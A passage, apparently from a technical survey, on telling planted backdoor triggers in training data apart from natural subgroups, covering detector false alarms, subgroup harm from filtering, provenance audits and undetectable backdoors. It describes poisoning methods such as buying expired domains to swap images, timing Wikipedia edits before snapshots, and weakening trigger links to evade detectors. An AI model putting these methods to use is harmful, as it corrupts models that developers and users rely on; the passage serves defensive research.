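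z = (p − p<sub>0</sub>) / √(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)/n).

Suppose half of the reviews in a collection are negative. If an attacker adds a rare word to 500 reviews and labels them all negative, the word has a z-score of about 22. An ordinary word such as "slow", found in 1,000 reviews of which 60% are negative, has a z-score of only about 6. But if 500 people write negative reviews of the same film, its title also has a z-score of about 22.

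The comparison with typical benign words leaves out the hardest cases, because most words appear in both positive and negative reviews, unlike the features of a natural subgroup. In the running example, the red squares and the hats both have a z-score of about 47 for the label "cat". A feature with a much weaker link to the label can also have a z-score of 47 if it is common, such as a sofa that appears in 5,000 images, of which 30% are labeled "cat".

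An attacker can also weaken the link between the trigger and the label. In the attack by Tang and colleagues, some images with the trigger keep their correct labels. If an attacker adds 250 correctly labeled horses and ships with red squares to the 250 images with red squares labeled "cat", the square's z-score falls from 47 to 30, and the sofas would then look more suspicious than the trigger.

Experiments on images have produced conflicting results on whether natural or planted triggers are more powerful for their size. Tao and colleagues conclude that natural triggers are often smaller than planted ones. Their method partly guarantees this result, because they optimized the natural triggers and rejected any larger than the planted ones. The attackers had chosen a patch that worked and had no need to minimize its size.

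*What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021) compares the two more directly by searching for patterns of the same size in a backdoored and an ordinary CIFAR-10 model. Patterns covering 1% of the image were highly effective on the backdoored model and had almost no effect on the ordinary one. The disagreement may have to do with image size. In a CIFAR-10 image, 1% is about ten pixels. The natural patch that Tao and colleagues found in an ImageNet model covered 0.9% of the image but contained nearly 500 pixels, which gives a search far more possible patterns to choose from.

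The 2021 experiment suggests another test. Patterns found on the ordinary model worked on the backdoored one, but the tiny patterns found on the backdoored model did not work on the ordinary one. A defender could therefore try a suspicious trigger on a model trained on other data. If it works there too, the cause is probably not poison in the first dataset alone. If it fails, the trigger could be poison or a natural feature of only the first dataset, such as a photo agency's watermark. A trigger can also fail because the two models have different architectures, as happened when triggers from ResNet-50 were tried on the vision transformer.

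The form of a trigger might be more informative than its strength. Ordinary photographs do not contain the distortions that warping produces, and natural warping triggers worked badly on all 20 CIFAR-10 models. A warping trigger that worked nearly every time would therefore be fairly good evidence of tampering. This reasoning doesn't apply to triggers such as hats, glasses or jeans, which do appear in ordinary photographs.

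### Tracing a trigger that has no poison

The relabeled photographs suit standard attribution tests because the researchers know which labels they changed. They could keep the correct labels on some photographs that contain jeans and check whether influence scores separate these from the poison, much as Li and colleagues did with harmless questions that contained the trigger. Like that test, this one would not show how a method treats correctly labeled examples that cause the behavior.

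Even when the data contains no poison, researchers can test whether an attribution is right by removing the highest-ranked images, retraining several models and measuring how much the trigger's effect falls. As a control, they should separately remove the same number of random images from the same class, because training on fewer cats could by itself make a model less likely to answer "cat".

Such a test could also show whether a trigger's effect comes from a few training images or many. If a natural trigger depends equally on all 5,000 cat images, removing the 250 highest-ranked ones would lower its effect by only about 5%, assuming the contributions add up. If a trigger depends entirely on 250 images with red squares, removing them would eliminate the effect. Some of the triggers that Tao and colleagues found may depend on many images, particularly those that resemble the target class in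 general.

A concentrated cause would help rule out that explanation, but the effect of the hats could be as concentrated as that of the squares.

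## Tests on unpoisoned data and the removal of real subgroups

Most datasets that defenders screen probably contain no poison, but most of the experiments with planted poison ran detectors only on poisoned data. Those experiments can count false alarms among the clean examples, but the count can be lower than it would be without the poison. Activation clustering splits each class into two clusters, and planted images often fill the smaller one. Without planted images, that cluster might hold a natural subgroup, such as the cats in hats.

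### Why most alarms are false when poison is rare

Suppose a dataset has a million examples, of which 1,000 are poison. A detector finds 95% of the poison and flags 1% of the clean examples:

- flagged poison: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
- flagged clean examples: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged examples, or 8.7%, are poison. For half of the flagged examples to be poison, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.095%.

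The number of alarms is also weak evidence of whether an attack took place. On a clean dataset of the same size, the detector would flag about 10,000 examples, only 940 fewer. If its false positive rate on this kind of data were 1.1% instead of 1%, it would flag 11,000 examples without any poison. A defender therefore has to know the false positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point to interpret the total, which requires testing the detector on unpoisoned data of the same kind.

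### False alarms on clean CIFAR-10

Tamang ran such a test on activation clustering, using the size rule with a limit of 35%. The test used five networks trained on the same unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images with different random seeds. The method flagged 1,731 of the 50,000 images (3.46%) with the first network, 1,499 (3.00%) with the second, and none with the other three. It also raised no false alarms in five runs on 4,708 chest X-rays.

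Tamang suspects that some networks separate natural groups within a class, such as near-duplicates or visual subtypes, but did not confirm this. The counts are compatible with it. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images, so a cluster within the 35% limit can contain up to 1,750. One class split 35% to 65% would explain the first count, and one split 30% to 70% would explain the second. If this happened, a defender who deleted the flagged images would lose about a third of one class and no images from the other nine.

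The images were the same each time, so the difference must have arisen during training. A defender could train several networks and distrust any alarm that appears with only some of them. The method gave steadier results on planted poison. At a poison rate of 1%, it found about 92% of the poison, with little variation between runs. But a distinctive natural subgroup could also set off alarms with several networks.

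Tamang also tried a stricter rule that flags an image only if activation clustering flags it and its spectral score is in the top 10% of its class. Some clean images still met both conditions in the same two runs.

At a poison rate of 10%, activation clustering flagged nothing in any of the five runs, even though the attack worked 97% of the time. At that rate, half of the target class was poison, so if k-means separated the poison correctly, each cluster would hold about 50% of the class, well above the 35% limit. Tamang did not check whether the clusters split this way. At a poison rate of 5%, poison made up a third of the class, just under the limit, and the method found 96% of it.

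A higher limit would not solve this. The smaller of two clusters cannot hold more than half of a class, so a limit of 50% would flag a cluster in every class, poisoned or not. With the 35% limit, the method raised more alarms in two of the clean runs than in any of the runs with the most poison.

### An audit by class and community

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at where false alarms occur. It studies graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as papers that cite each other, partly from each item's neighbors. An attacker can create a backdoor by attaching a few fake items to real ones and giving the real ones the target label.

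Their detector gives each item two scores. One measures how easily a model can reconstruct the item's features from its neighbors, since trigger patterns tend to be easy to memorize. The other measures how much the predictions for its neighbors change when the item's features are hidden. The detector takes no action unless at least five of the most suspicious items share a label, so unlike spectral signatures, it can leave a dataset untouched.

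The researchers ran the detector five times on each of four unpoisoned graphs. It flagged nothing on two of them. On PubMed, a network of 19,717 medical papers, it flagged an average of 2.2 papers per run (0.011%), and on a network of 169,343 papers it flagged an average of 3.2 (0.002%). On every graph, at least three of the five runs had no false alarms.

None of the 11 false alarms on PubMed were in the smallest class, which contains 21% of the papers. The other two classes had six and five. Three of the false alarms were among the 5% of papers with the most links, though none were in the top 100. Fewer than one would be expected in that 5% by chance, but 11 cases are too few to show that the detector falsely flags well-connected papers more often.

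The most direct test of a natural subgroup used Cora, a smaller citation network. The researchers took a natural community, a set of papers with many links to each other, and shifted the features of all its members in the same way by up to eight standard deviations. The detector flagged no papers at any size of shift. It can evidently leave a merely unusual group unflagged, while a method that searches for outliers might mistake such a group for poison.

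However, shifting a community's features does not necessarily make it act as a trigger. A harder test would use legitimate items that strongly affect their neighbors' labels, such as a handbook that nearly all papers in one field cite. This detector is designed to detect that kind of influence, so it might flag the handbook.

Requiring more than five suspicious items with the same label would reduce false alarms but could miss small attacks. Yang and colleagues suggest requiring the smallest number that keeps the false positive rate on clean data below a chosen limit, then measuring the rate again whenever the data changes.

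### What an average false positive rate can hide

The overall false positive rate is a weighted average of the rates in each subgroup:

overall rate = Σ (subgroup's share of the clean data × false positive rate in that subgroup).

A small subgroup has little effect on the overall false positive rate. The unpoisoned dataset has 50,000 images, of which 250 are cats in hats. One detector flags 1% of every kind of image, including two or three of the cats in hats. Another flags all 250 cats in hats and 249 (0.5%) of the other images. Both have an overall false positive rate of 1%, but the second removes the entire subgroup.

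Something similar may have happened in a published experiment. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) multiplies an image's pixel values by constants from 2 to 12 and checks whether the network still gives it the same label. Labels of ordinary images tend to change as the pixels get brighter, while backdoored images tend to keep the target label. To make the test more accurate, the method first masks the image to keep mainly the part where the trigger seems to be.

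The method could find all the poison at a false positive rate of 20%. With 5,000 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, that would mean removing 9,000 of the 45,000 clean ones. Its built-in threshold flagged fewer clean images, between 10% and 16% in CIFAR-10 and between 0.3% and 0.6% in two datasets with 200 classes. In a test where 0.3% of the images were poisoned, the threshold found 90% of the poison and flagged 12% of the clean images, so about 98% of the images it flagged were clean.

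These false positive rates are close to the share of one class, which is 10% in CIFAR-10 and 0.5% in a dataset with 200 equal classes. The changes in accuracy are also consistent with losing about one class. After Pal and colleagues retrained on the filtered CIFAR-10 data, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 88–89% to between 79% and 83%. A network that had never seen one of the ten classes but classified the other nine as well as before would score about 79%. In the datasets with 200 classes, where losing one class would lower accuracy by less than half a percentage point, accuracy hardly changed.

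The filter may therefore have removed most of one class, possibly because masking makes clean images look much alike. If the network labels the masked images "frog", real frogs keep their label under the test and look poisoned, while cats and trucks change label and pass. The averages do not prove this, but false positive rates for each class would show whether it happened.

*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* recommends evaluating screening within benign subgroups, which would catch such losses. The review also recommends reporting attack success for each subgroup, because an attacker may target an existing subgroup and leave overall performance almost unchanged.

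Following this advice is harder for subgroups than for classes because few datasets label attributes such as wearing a hat. Small samples also leave the rates uncertain. If a detector flags none of 20 cats in hats, the true rate at which it flags that subgroup could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A defender who searches hundreds of possible subgroups will also find some with high rates by chance, and should check those on new data.

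### Accuracy on rare groups after filtering

A high false positive rate in a subgroup may do little harm if the model can learn to recognize the subgroup's members from other examples. To find out, researchers have to retrain the model on the filtered data and measure its accuracy on each group.

In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested EPIc on unpoisoned data. EPIc is a defense that repeatedly removes training examples whose gradients are unlike those of other examples. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, contains 4,795 training images of land birds and waterbirds. Most of the waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 appear on land. Those 56 images form a natural subgroup distinguished by lacking the background that usually goes with their label.

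The defense removed members of rare groups along with the poison. In one comparison, accuracy on the worst-off group fell from 55% to 41% when the defense removed the rare examples. Stronger filtering removed more poison but also more of the rare examples.

The researchers found the opposite problem in methods that try to help rare groups. Just Train Twice trains a first model, then gives extra weight to the examples that model misclassified. Sohoni and colleagues' method, GEORGE, looks for clusters within each class and gives extra weight to the small ones. Neither method needs group labels. The table shows the share of each kind of example that these methods selected for extra weight when 1% of the data was dirty-label backdoor poison. CelebA is a collection of face photographs, and its rarest group here is blond men.

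| Method and dataset | Poison | Rarest group | Common groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | 98.5% | 94.6% | 5.0% |
| Just Train Twice, CelebA | 99.9% | 96.7% | 9.8% |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds | 98.5% | 93.4% | 12.5% |

Both methods separated rare examples from common ones but treated the poison as another rare group. Giving the poison extra weight made the attacks more effective, in one case raising the success rate from 0% to over 97%. The researchers also prove that, under certain assumptions, a rule that uses only the loss cannot distinguish poison from legitimate rare examples.

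Combining the two approaches did not help much. A strict filter removed so many rare examples that the second method could no longer improve accuracy on them, and a lenient filter left in poison that the second method then amplified.

These results are most relevant to defenses that assume poison is hard to learn. The attackers also put their backdoor poison in the same class as the rarest group, which made the two harder to separate. A defense that looks for examples the model learns unusually easily would probably keep the images of waterbirds on land, but it might remove images of cats in hats if the hats made them easy to classify.

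Defenses that change the training instead of deleting data can also harm rare groups. *Mithridates* (2023) reports an experiment that cut the "cat" class in CIFAR-10 from 5,000 images to 500. Training settings that made the model more resistant to backdoors lowered its accuracy on cats. The paper's explanation is that a model that does not learn rare patterns is less likely to learn a backdoor.

Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, tested a filter that removes unusual examples to protect privacy, by making it harder to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. They found only mild harm to minority groups when the groups were large enough or the filter removed few examples.

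A defense can consider subgroup performance when deciding what to delete. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) searches for abnormal examples within each subgroup of each class, then tests whether removing a suspicious set improves the retrained model's accuracy and fairness on clean validation data. This test could protect cats in hats if the validation data contained enough of them, because deleting the training examples would probably lower accuracy on the validation examples. However, the defender needs to know the subgroups in advance and have a trusted validation set that represents them.

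### Using attribution to correct natural bias

Deleting legitimate examples can also help a subgroup. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, use attribution scores to find training examples that make a model worse on the groups where it already does badly. Their method, D3M, works as follows:

1. Collect validation examples and record which group each belongs to. The training data needs no group labels.
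2. Use TRAK to estimate how much each training example helps or harms the model on each validation example.
3. Average these scores within each group, which gives a score τ<sub>g</sub>(i) for the effect of training example i on group g.
4. Combine the group scores, with more weight on groups where the model has a high loss L<sub>g</sub>:

   A(i) = Σ<sub>g</sub> exp(L<sub>g</sub>) τ<sub>g</sub>(i) / Σ<sub>g</sub> exp(L<sub>g</sub>).

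5. Remove every training example with a negative A(i) and retrain.

D3M can remove a real, correctly labeled photograph because of its effect on another group. In the running example, suppose the model often labels horses in hats "cat". Its loss is 2.0 on horses in hats and 0.1 on cats in hats, so D3M weights these groups 0.87 and 0.13. A training image of a cat in a hat has a score of −0.02 for the horses and +0.03 for the cats. Its combined score is 0.87 × (−0.02) + 0.13 × 0.03, or about −0.013, so D3M would remove it. With equal weights, the score would be +0.005 and the image would stay.

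Jain and colleagues tested D3M on four unpoisoned datasets in which a label tends to go with an irrelevant feature. In CelebA-Age, for instance, the task is to classify faces as young or old, but most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, meaning the group with the lowest accuracy. GroupDRO, included for comparison, trains the model to reduce its loss on the worst group and needs group labels for all the training data.

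| Dataset | Ordinary training | D3M | D3M without group labels | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-Age | 56.7% | 75.6% | 76.0% | 74.8% |
| CelebA-Blond | 45.9% | 90.0% | 83.8% | 90.6% |
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 87.2% | 81.0% | 72.5% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 67.2% | 76.0% | 75.0% | 77.7% |

On CelebA-Age, making all groups the same size would have required deleting 30,000 of the 50,000 training images. D3M got better results by deleting about 10,000. Deleting images at random did not have the same effect, so D3M's scores had identified examples that contributed more than others to the problem.

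Many of the most harmful images belonged to recognizable subgroups, such as people labeled "young" with gray hair and people labeled "old" with bushy eyebrows. A large share of the images in these subgroups seemed mislabeled, so some of the improvement may have come from removing mislabeled images. Deleting all the images in the five worst subgroups raised accuracy on the worst-off group to 68.4%, less than D3M achieved by choosing individual images to delete.

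D3M uses much the same procedure as the attribution tests on backdoors, but it worked on data that contained no poison. Removing an unwanted behavior with this procedure is therefore not evidence that an attacker planted the examples responsible.

The version without group labels resembles spectral signatures. Within each class, it finds the direction along which the validation examples' attribution scores vary most, then treats the examples at one end as a group. Jain and colleagues always put 35% of the class in this group, so the method returns a group even if the class has no meaningful division.

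They also applied it to seven ImageNet classes. For tench, a fish, the main direction separated photographs with people in them from those without, and for cauliflower, it separated cooked from uncooked. Retraining without the harmful examples improved accuracy on the worst-off groups in these classes, with little effect on overall accuracy. Someone using the tench direction to look for a planted trigger would instead have found a natural subgroup, photographs of people posing with fish they had caught.

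## Provenance audits and the conclusions they support

It is easy to guess how photographs of people posing with their tench came about. The origin of photographs of cats in hats is harder to judge because an attacker could submit the same pictures that owners would share. A provenance record describes each example's history, which spectral scores, clusters and influence estimates leave out.

### What a provenance record contains

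A useful record covers an image's source, who contributed it and when, its labeling history and any edits. It also includes a hash, a short code that a program computes from the contents of a file. In practice, even a tiny change to the file gives a different hash. Here are two hypothetical records from the running example:

| Part of the record | Car with a red square, labeled "cat" | Cat in a hat |
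|---|---|---|
| Source | Page on a photo-sharing site | Page on the same site |
| Contributor | Account opened on May 2 | Account opened six years earlier |
| Time of upload | May 2, with 249 other images | Three years earlier, on its own |
| Labeling history | Two annotators chose "cat" on May 5 | Two annotators chose "cat" on May 5 |
| Edits | Contributor replaced the file on May 9 | Dataset's maintainers resized the image on May 6 |
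| Hash | Current file does not match the hash from May 5 | Resized copy has its own hash, with a link to the original |

In the first record, the annotators correctly labeled an image of a cat, and four days later the contributor replaced it with an image of a stamped car, which made the label wrong. Someone with only the final dataset could see that the label was wrong, but not whether the annotators or the contributor caused the error.

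### Filtering by source

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, used such records to filter training data, which they believed nobody had done before. Their method assumes that an attacker controls only some of the sources, so poison should be concentrated in a few of them. If the defender has a trusted set, it works as follows:

1. Group the untrusted examples by one part of the record, such as the device or account they came from.
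2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another without the first group.
3. Compare the two models' accuracy on the trusted set.
4. Remove the group for good if the model trained without it is more accurate.
5. Repeat this for every other group.

Removing one poisoned example may change accuracy too little to notice, but removing every example that came from a compromised device can change it noticeably. Testing whole sources also takes only one comparison per source instead of one per example.

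A defender without a trusted set can split each source's data at random between training and evaluation. When testing a source, the defender has to leave its data out of both parts. In a simulation by Baracaldo and colleagues with 200 legitimate points and 30 poisoned ones, removing the poison from only the training data lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the poison in the evaluation data still counted as correct. The method would therefore have kept the source. Removing the poison from both parts raised accuracy to 93%.

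In the main tests, each simulated device sent either only clean data or only poison. With two compromised devices, the filter needed at least 120 trusted examples to do better than no defense. With 280, it came close to the accuracy of a model trained on clean data alone. When 10% of the devices were compromised and each device sent 50 examples, the filter lowered accuracy from 86% to 83%, presumably by removing data from honest devices.

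These attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy. A backdoor leaves accuracy almost unchanged, so this comparison would probably miss whoever supplied the 250 squares. But the method also works with other measures of performance. An auditor who suspects red squares could compare how often each model labels a horse with a red square as "cat", then look for the source whose removal lowers that rate.

Both measures can mislead the auditor if one photo agency supplied all the cats in hats. Removing the agency's pictures could stop the model from labeling horses in hats "cat", so the agency would look like an attacker. Ordinary accuracy would favor keeping the pictures if the trusted set contained enough cats in hats. If it contained none, the models trained with and without the pictures would be about equally accurate. Random variation could then determine whether the auditor removes the agency's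 pictures, because the rule is to remove a source for any improvement, however small.

### Images that change after a dataset lists them

Baracaldo and colleagues assume that nobody can forge the provenance records, but many web datasets have hardly any. Large image collections often consist of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an image can change after the maintainers list it and before someone downloads it. For example, domain names expire, and whoever buys one can put a different image at the old address. The caption stays the same, so a picture of a car could end up with a caption about a cat.

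"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images. In a test on a copy of the data, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, without changing any captions made a model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time.

Text collections can have a similar problem. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in it even if volunteers soon undo the edit. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, assuming no other obstacles, such as limits on how fast one person can edit.

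They also checked whether anyone had already used expired domains for poisoning by looking for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now returned different images. In CC3M, a collection of 3.3 million captioned images, they found one such domain among those with more than ten images. It belonged to a domain-name speculator and returned an advertisement for every image request. Comparing hashes turned up two more domains, but their registrations had lapsed without a change of owner, and the sites had saved the images in a new format. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed within nine months of release, but the researchers found no sign of an attack.

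A changed hash is weak evidence of poisoning. Of the CC3M images still online in 2023, 1.1 million matched the originals from 2018 and 1.8 million, or 62%, did not. Innocent causes include resizing, cropping and uploading a sharper version. If 62% of innocent images fail the check, a poisoned image is at most 1.6 times (1/0.62) as likely to fail as an innocent one. Discarding every image that fails would stop this kind of attack but would also delete most of the dataset. The losses could fall mainly on subgroups whose images come from websites that often reprocess them.

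### Practice in 2025 and 2026

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets began to include hashes of their images. Three large collections released after the first version of the paper still did not include hashes.

*AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and security agencies in four countries, recommends that organizations keep a signed ledger, which people can add to but not rewrite, in addition to hashes. Whoever changes the data signs the change, and even a resized or cropped copy becomes a new entry. If the database fails a certificate check before training, the organization should stop and audit the data.

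The guidance also recommends content credentials, which attach a protected record of origin and edits to a media file. A credential could confirm when someone photographed a cat in a hat and how they cropped the picture, but not why they took or shared it.

Data collected directly from the web may have no original version to compare it with. The guidance suggests trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would make poisoning harder, but it would also exclude many genuine photographs of cats in hats, which may appear only on their owners' pages.

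In March 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and agencies from seven other countries, including New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), updated their advice on AI supply chains. The joint text, which appears in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (NCSC-NZ, 2026), explains that a hash cannot reveal changes made before the source published the data. It describes methods for tracking every change since a dataset's creation as still under development. In the meantime, it advises organizations to test outside data on isolated systems before using it and to keep an inventory of their AI systems' components.

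The 2026 guidance also reports that attackers are already poisoning training data, though it doesn't name a case. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

### Five claims about a suspicious group

An auditor who calls a group of 250 images poison is making several claims at once. They are listed here roughly in order of difficulty:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
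|---|---|
| These examples share a feature. | Inspection of the images, or a pattern that software recovers from them |
| They cause the behavior. | Retraining without them and, for comparison, without random examples |
| They came from one source. | Records of contributors, addresses and upload times |
| Someone altered them. | Earlier copies of the same images |
| Someone meant to plant a trigger. | Evidence of what a person knew, wanted or did |

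Looking at the images may be enough to find a shared feature. If it is a small mark in a fixed place, software can sometimes recover it. Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025), in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, describe a method that needs no trusted set. Its main steps are:

1. Train a very small network, which can learn a simple mark but is bad at recognizing whole animals.
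2. In each class, pick the 20 images that the network labels correctly with the most confidence. These are the suspects.
3. Find the pixels that strongly affect the network's output and vary little among the suspects.
4. Average the suspects at those pixels to get a candidate pattern.
5. Paste the pattern onto images from other classes, which are presumably clean. Keep it only if the network then gives many of them the suspects' label.

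The last step rules out patterns that the suspect examples share but that don't affect the network's output. The method then searches the training data for the remaining patterns.

In tests with an opaque trigger, one target label and 10% poison, the method had an average F1 score of 99%. F1 combines precision with the share of poison found. When every class was a target, the score was 94% on CIFAR-10 and 67% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The Tiny ImageNet score fell to zero when the triggers were also 90% transparent.

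A photo agency's watermark could pass the same check if the network relied on it. The method would probably miss the hats because they vary in color and position. A recovered pattern therefore does not show who put it in the images, and a trigger may exist even when the method finds no pattern.

The pattern also does not show which images taught the model to respond to it. Tao and colleagues found effective patches for models that nobody was known to have poisoned. To check whether the 250 images are the cause, the auditor can use the removal test from the earlier experiments, retraining without them and, as a control, without 250 random cats. The results might look like this:

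| Training data | Horses with squares labeled "cat" | Horses in hats labeled "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 90% | 60% |
| Without the 250 suspects | 2% | 3% |
| Without 250 random cats | 89% | 59% |

These hypothetical results would be good evidence that the squares caused one behavior and the hats caused the other. A natural subgroup therefore passes this test too.

Records can show whether the images came from one source if they also show who controls each address. If an attacker buys 50 expired domains, the images come from 50 addresses, but the purchase dates or a common owner could connect the domains.

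Suspicious examples can also come from a single source without anyone having planted them. If a hospital prints its initials in the corner of every X-ray and most of its patients have pneumonia, a model could learn that the initials mean pneumonia. Similarly, one photographer who likes to put hats on cats could have taken all 250 pictures.

To show that someone altered the images, the auditor needs earlier copies and should compare the pictures themselves as well as their hashes. If the archived originals have no red squares, someone must have added the squares later. But the hospital could also have added its initials later, perhaps when it moved its files to a new system. And if an attacker stamped the images before anyone archived them, the archive would contain the squares too.

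Intent is the hardest to show because it requires evidence about a person, such as messages about the plan or signs that a contributor of stamped images later used the same stamp to fool the finished model. Changed images under one owner's control are not enough. One new owner controlled all the changed images on the advertising domain that Carlini and colleagues found, but that owner was apparently just trying to make money from the domain.

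### A worked example with odds

An auditor will often have to weigh several signs that could each be innocent. Bayes' rule gives a way to combine them:

new odds of poison = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a sign is if the group is poison than if it is a natural subgroup. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose that groups like this one include one poison group for every 20 natural subgroups. The auditor finds that all 250 images came from one source. This is true of 40% of poison groups and 5% of natural subgroups, so the likelihood ratio is 8. The auditor then finds that the feature is missing from archived originals. This is true of 90% of poison groups and 1% of natural subgroups, so the ratio is 90.

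| Evidence so far | Odds of poison | Probability of poison |
|---|---|---|
| None from the records | 1 to 20 | 5% |
| Single source | 8 to 20 | 29% |
| Single source and mismatch with the originals | 720 to 20 | 97% |

So a single source is far from proof, but the mismatch makes poison very likely. The removal test would hardly change the odds if the auditor already knew that the feature acted as a trigger, because natural subgroups that cause such behavior also pass the test.

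The calculation assumes that the two signs are independent within each kind of group, which may not be true for natural subgroups. For example, a photo agency that adds a watermark to its whole collection produces a group with both a single source and a mismatch. Suppose 18% of natural subgroups from a single source have a mismatch. Since only 5% come from a single source, this is compatible with 1% of all natural subgroups having a mismatch. The likelihood ratio for the mismatch is then 90%/18%, or 5, and the probability of poison is only 67%.

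The auditor could check the supplier's other images. If its pictures of dogs and birds gained the same watermark on the same day, a change to the whole collection is the more likely explanation. It would be more suspicious if only the pictures labeled "cat" had changed.

The records can also lower the estimated probability of poison. With the first set of numbers, it falls from 29% to about 4% if the images from the single source match their archived originals. It doesn't reach zero because an attacker could have added the feature before anyone archived the images.

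The result also depends on the starting odds. If those were 1 to 1,000, the same two signs would give a probability of only 42%, even if they were independent. Realistic numbers for this calculation are hard to find. The audits by Carlini and colleagues help show how often files and owners change for innocent reasons, but they found no attacks, so they can't be used to estimate how often the same signs accompany poison.

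### Missing records and hidden causes

Provenance records can be incomplete or false. The NSA lists missing metadata and malicious changes to metadata among the risks to AI data. A signed ledger makes later changes visible, but the first entry can still be false. A gap in the records is not strong evidence of an attack, because many honest contributors keep poor records.

Attribution scores can also be manipulated. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) examines models that several participants train together, each on their own data. One participant could greatly raise its measured contribution without making the model less accurate, and the shares credited to most of the others fell. Such scores could therefore mislead an auditor who used them to decide which supplier to investigate.

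Some poison cannot be seen in the training examples. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) write in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* that they cannot point to their own poison in the data even when they know what opinion it promotes. Source records could still help. If the auditor knows which behavior to measure, retraining without each supplier's data in turn can reveal who supplied the cause.

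Even a complete record of clean training data does not rule out a backdoor, because someone could have tampered with the training itself. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for certain kinds of model, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Whoever trains such a model can use clean data and the agreed procedure but still plant a backdoor by tampering only with the procedure's random numbers. No efficient test of the model and its data can find the backdoor. A customer who outsources training would therefore also need proof of how the training ran, including where its random numbers came from.
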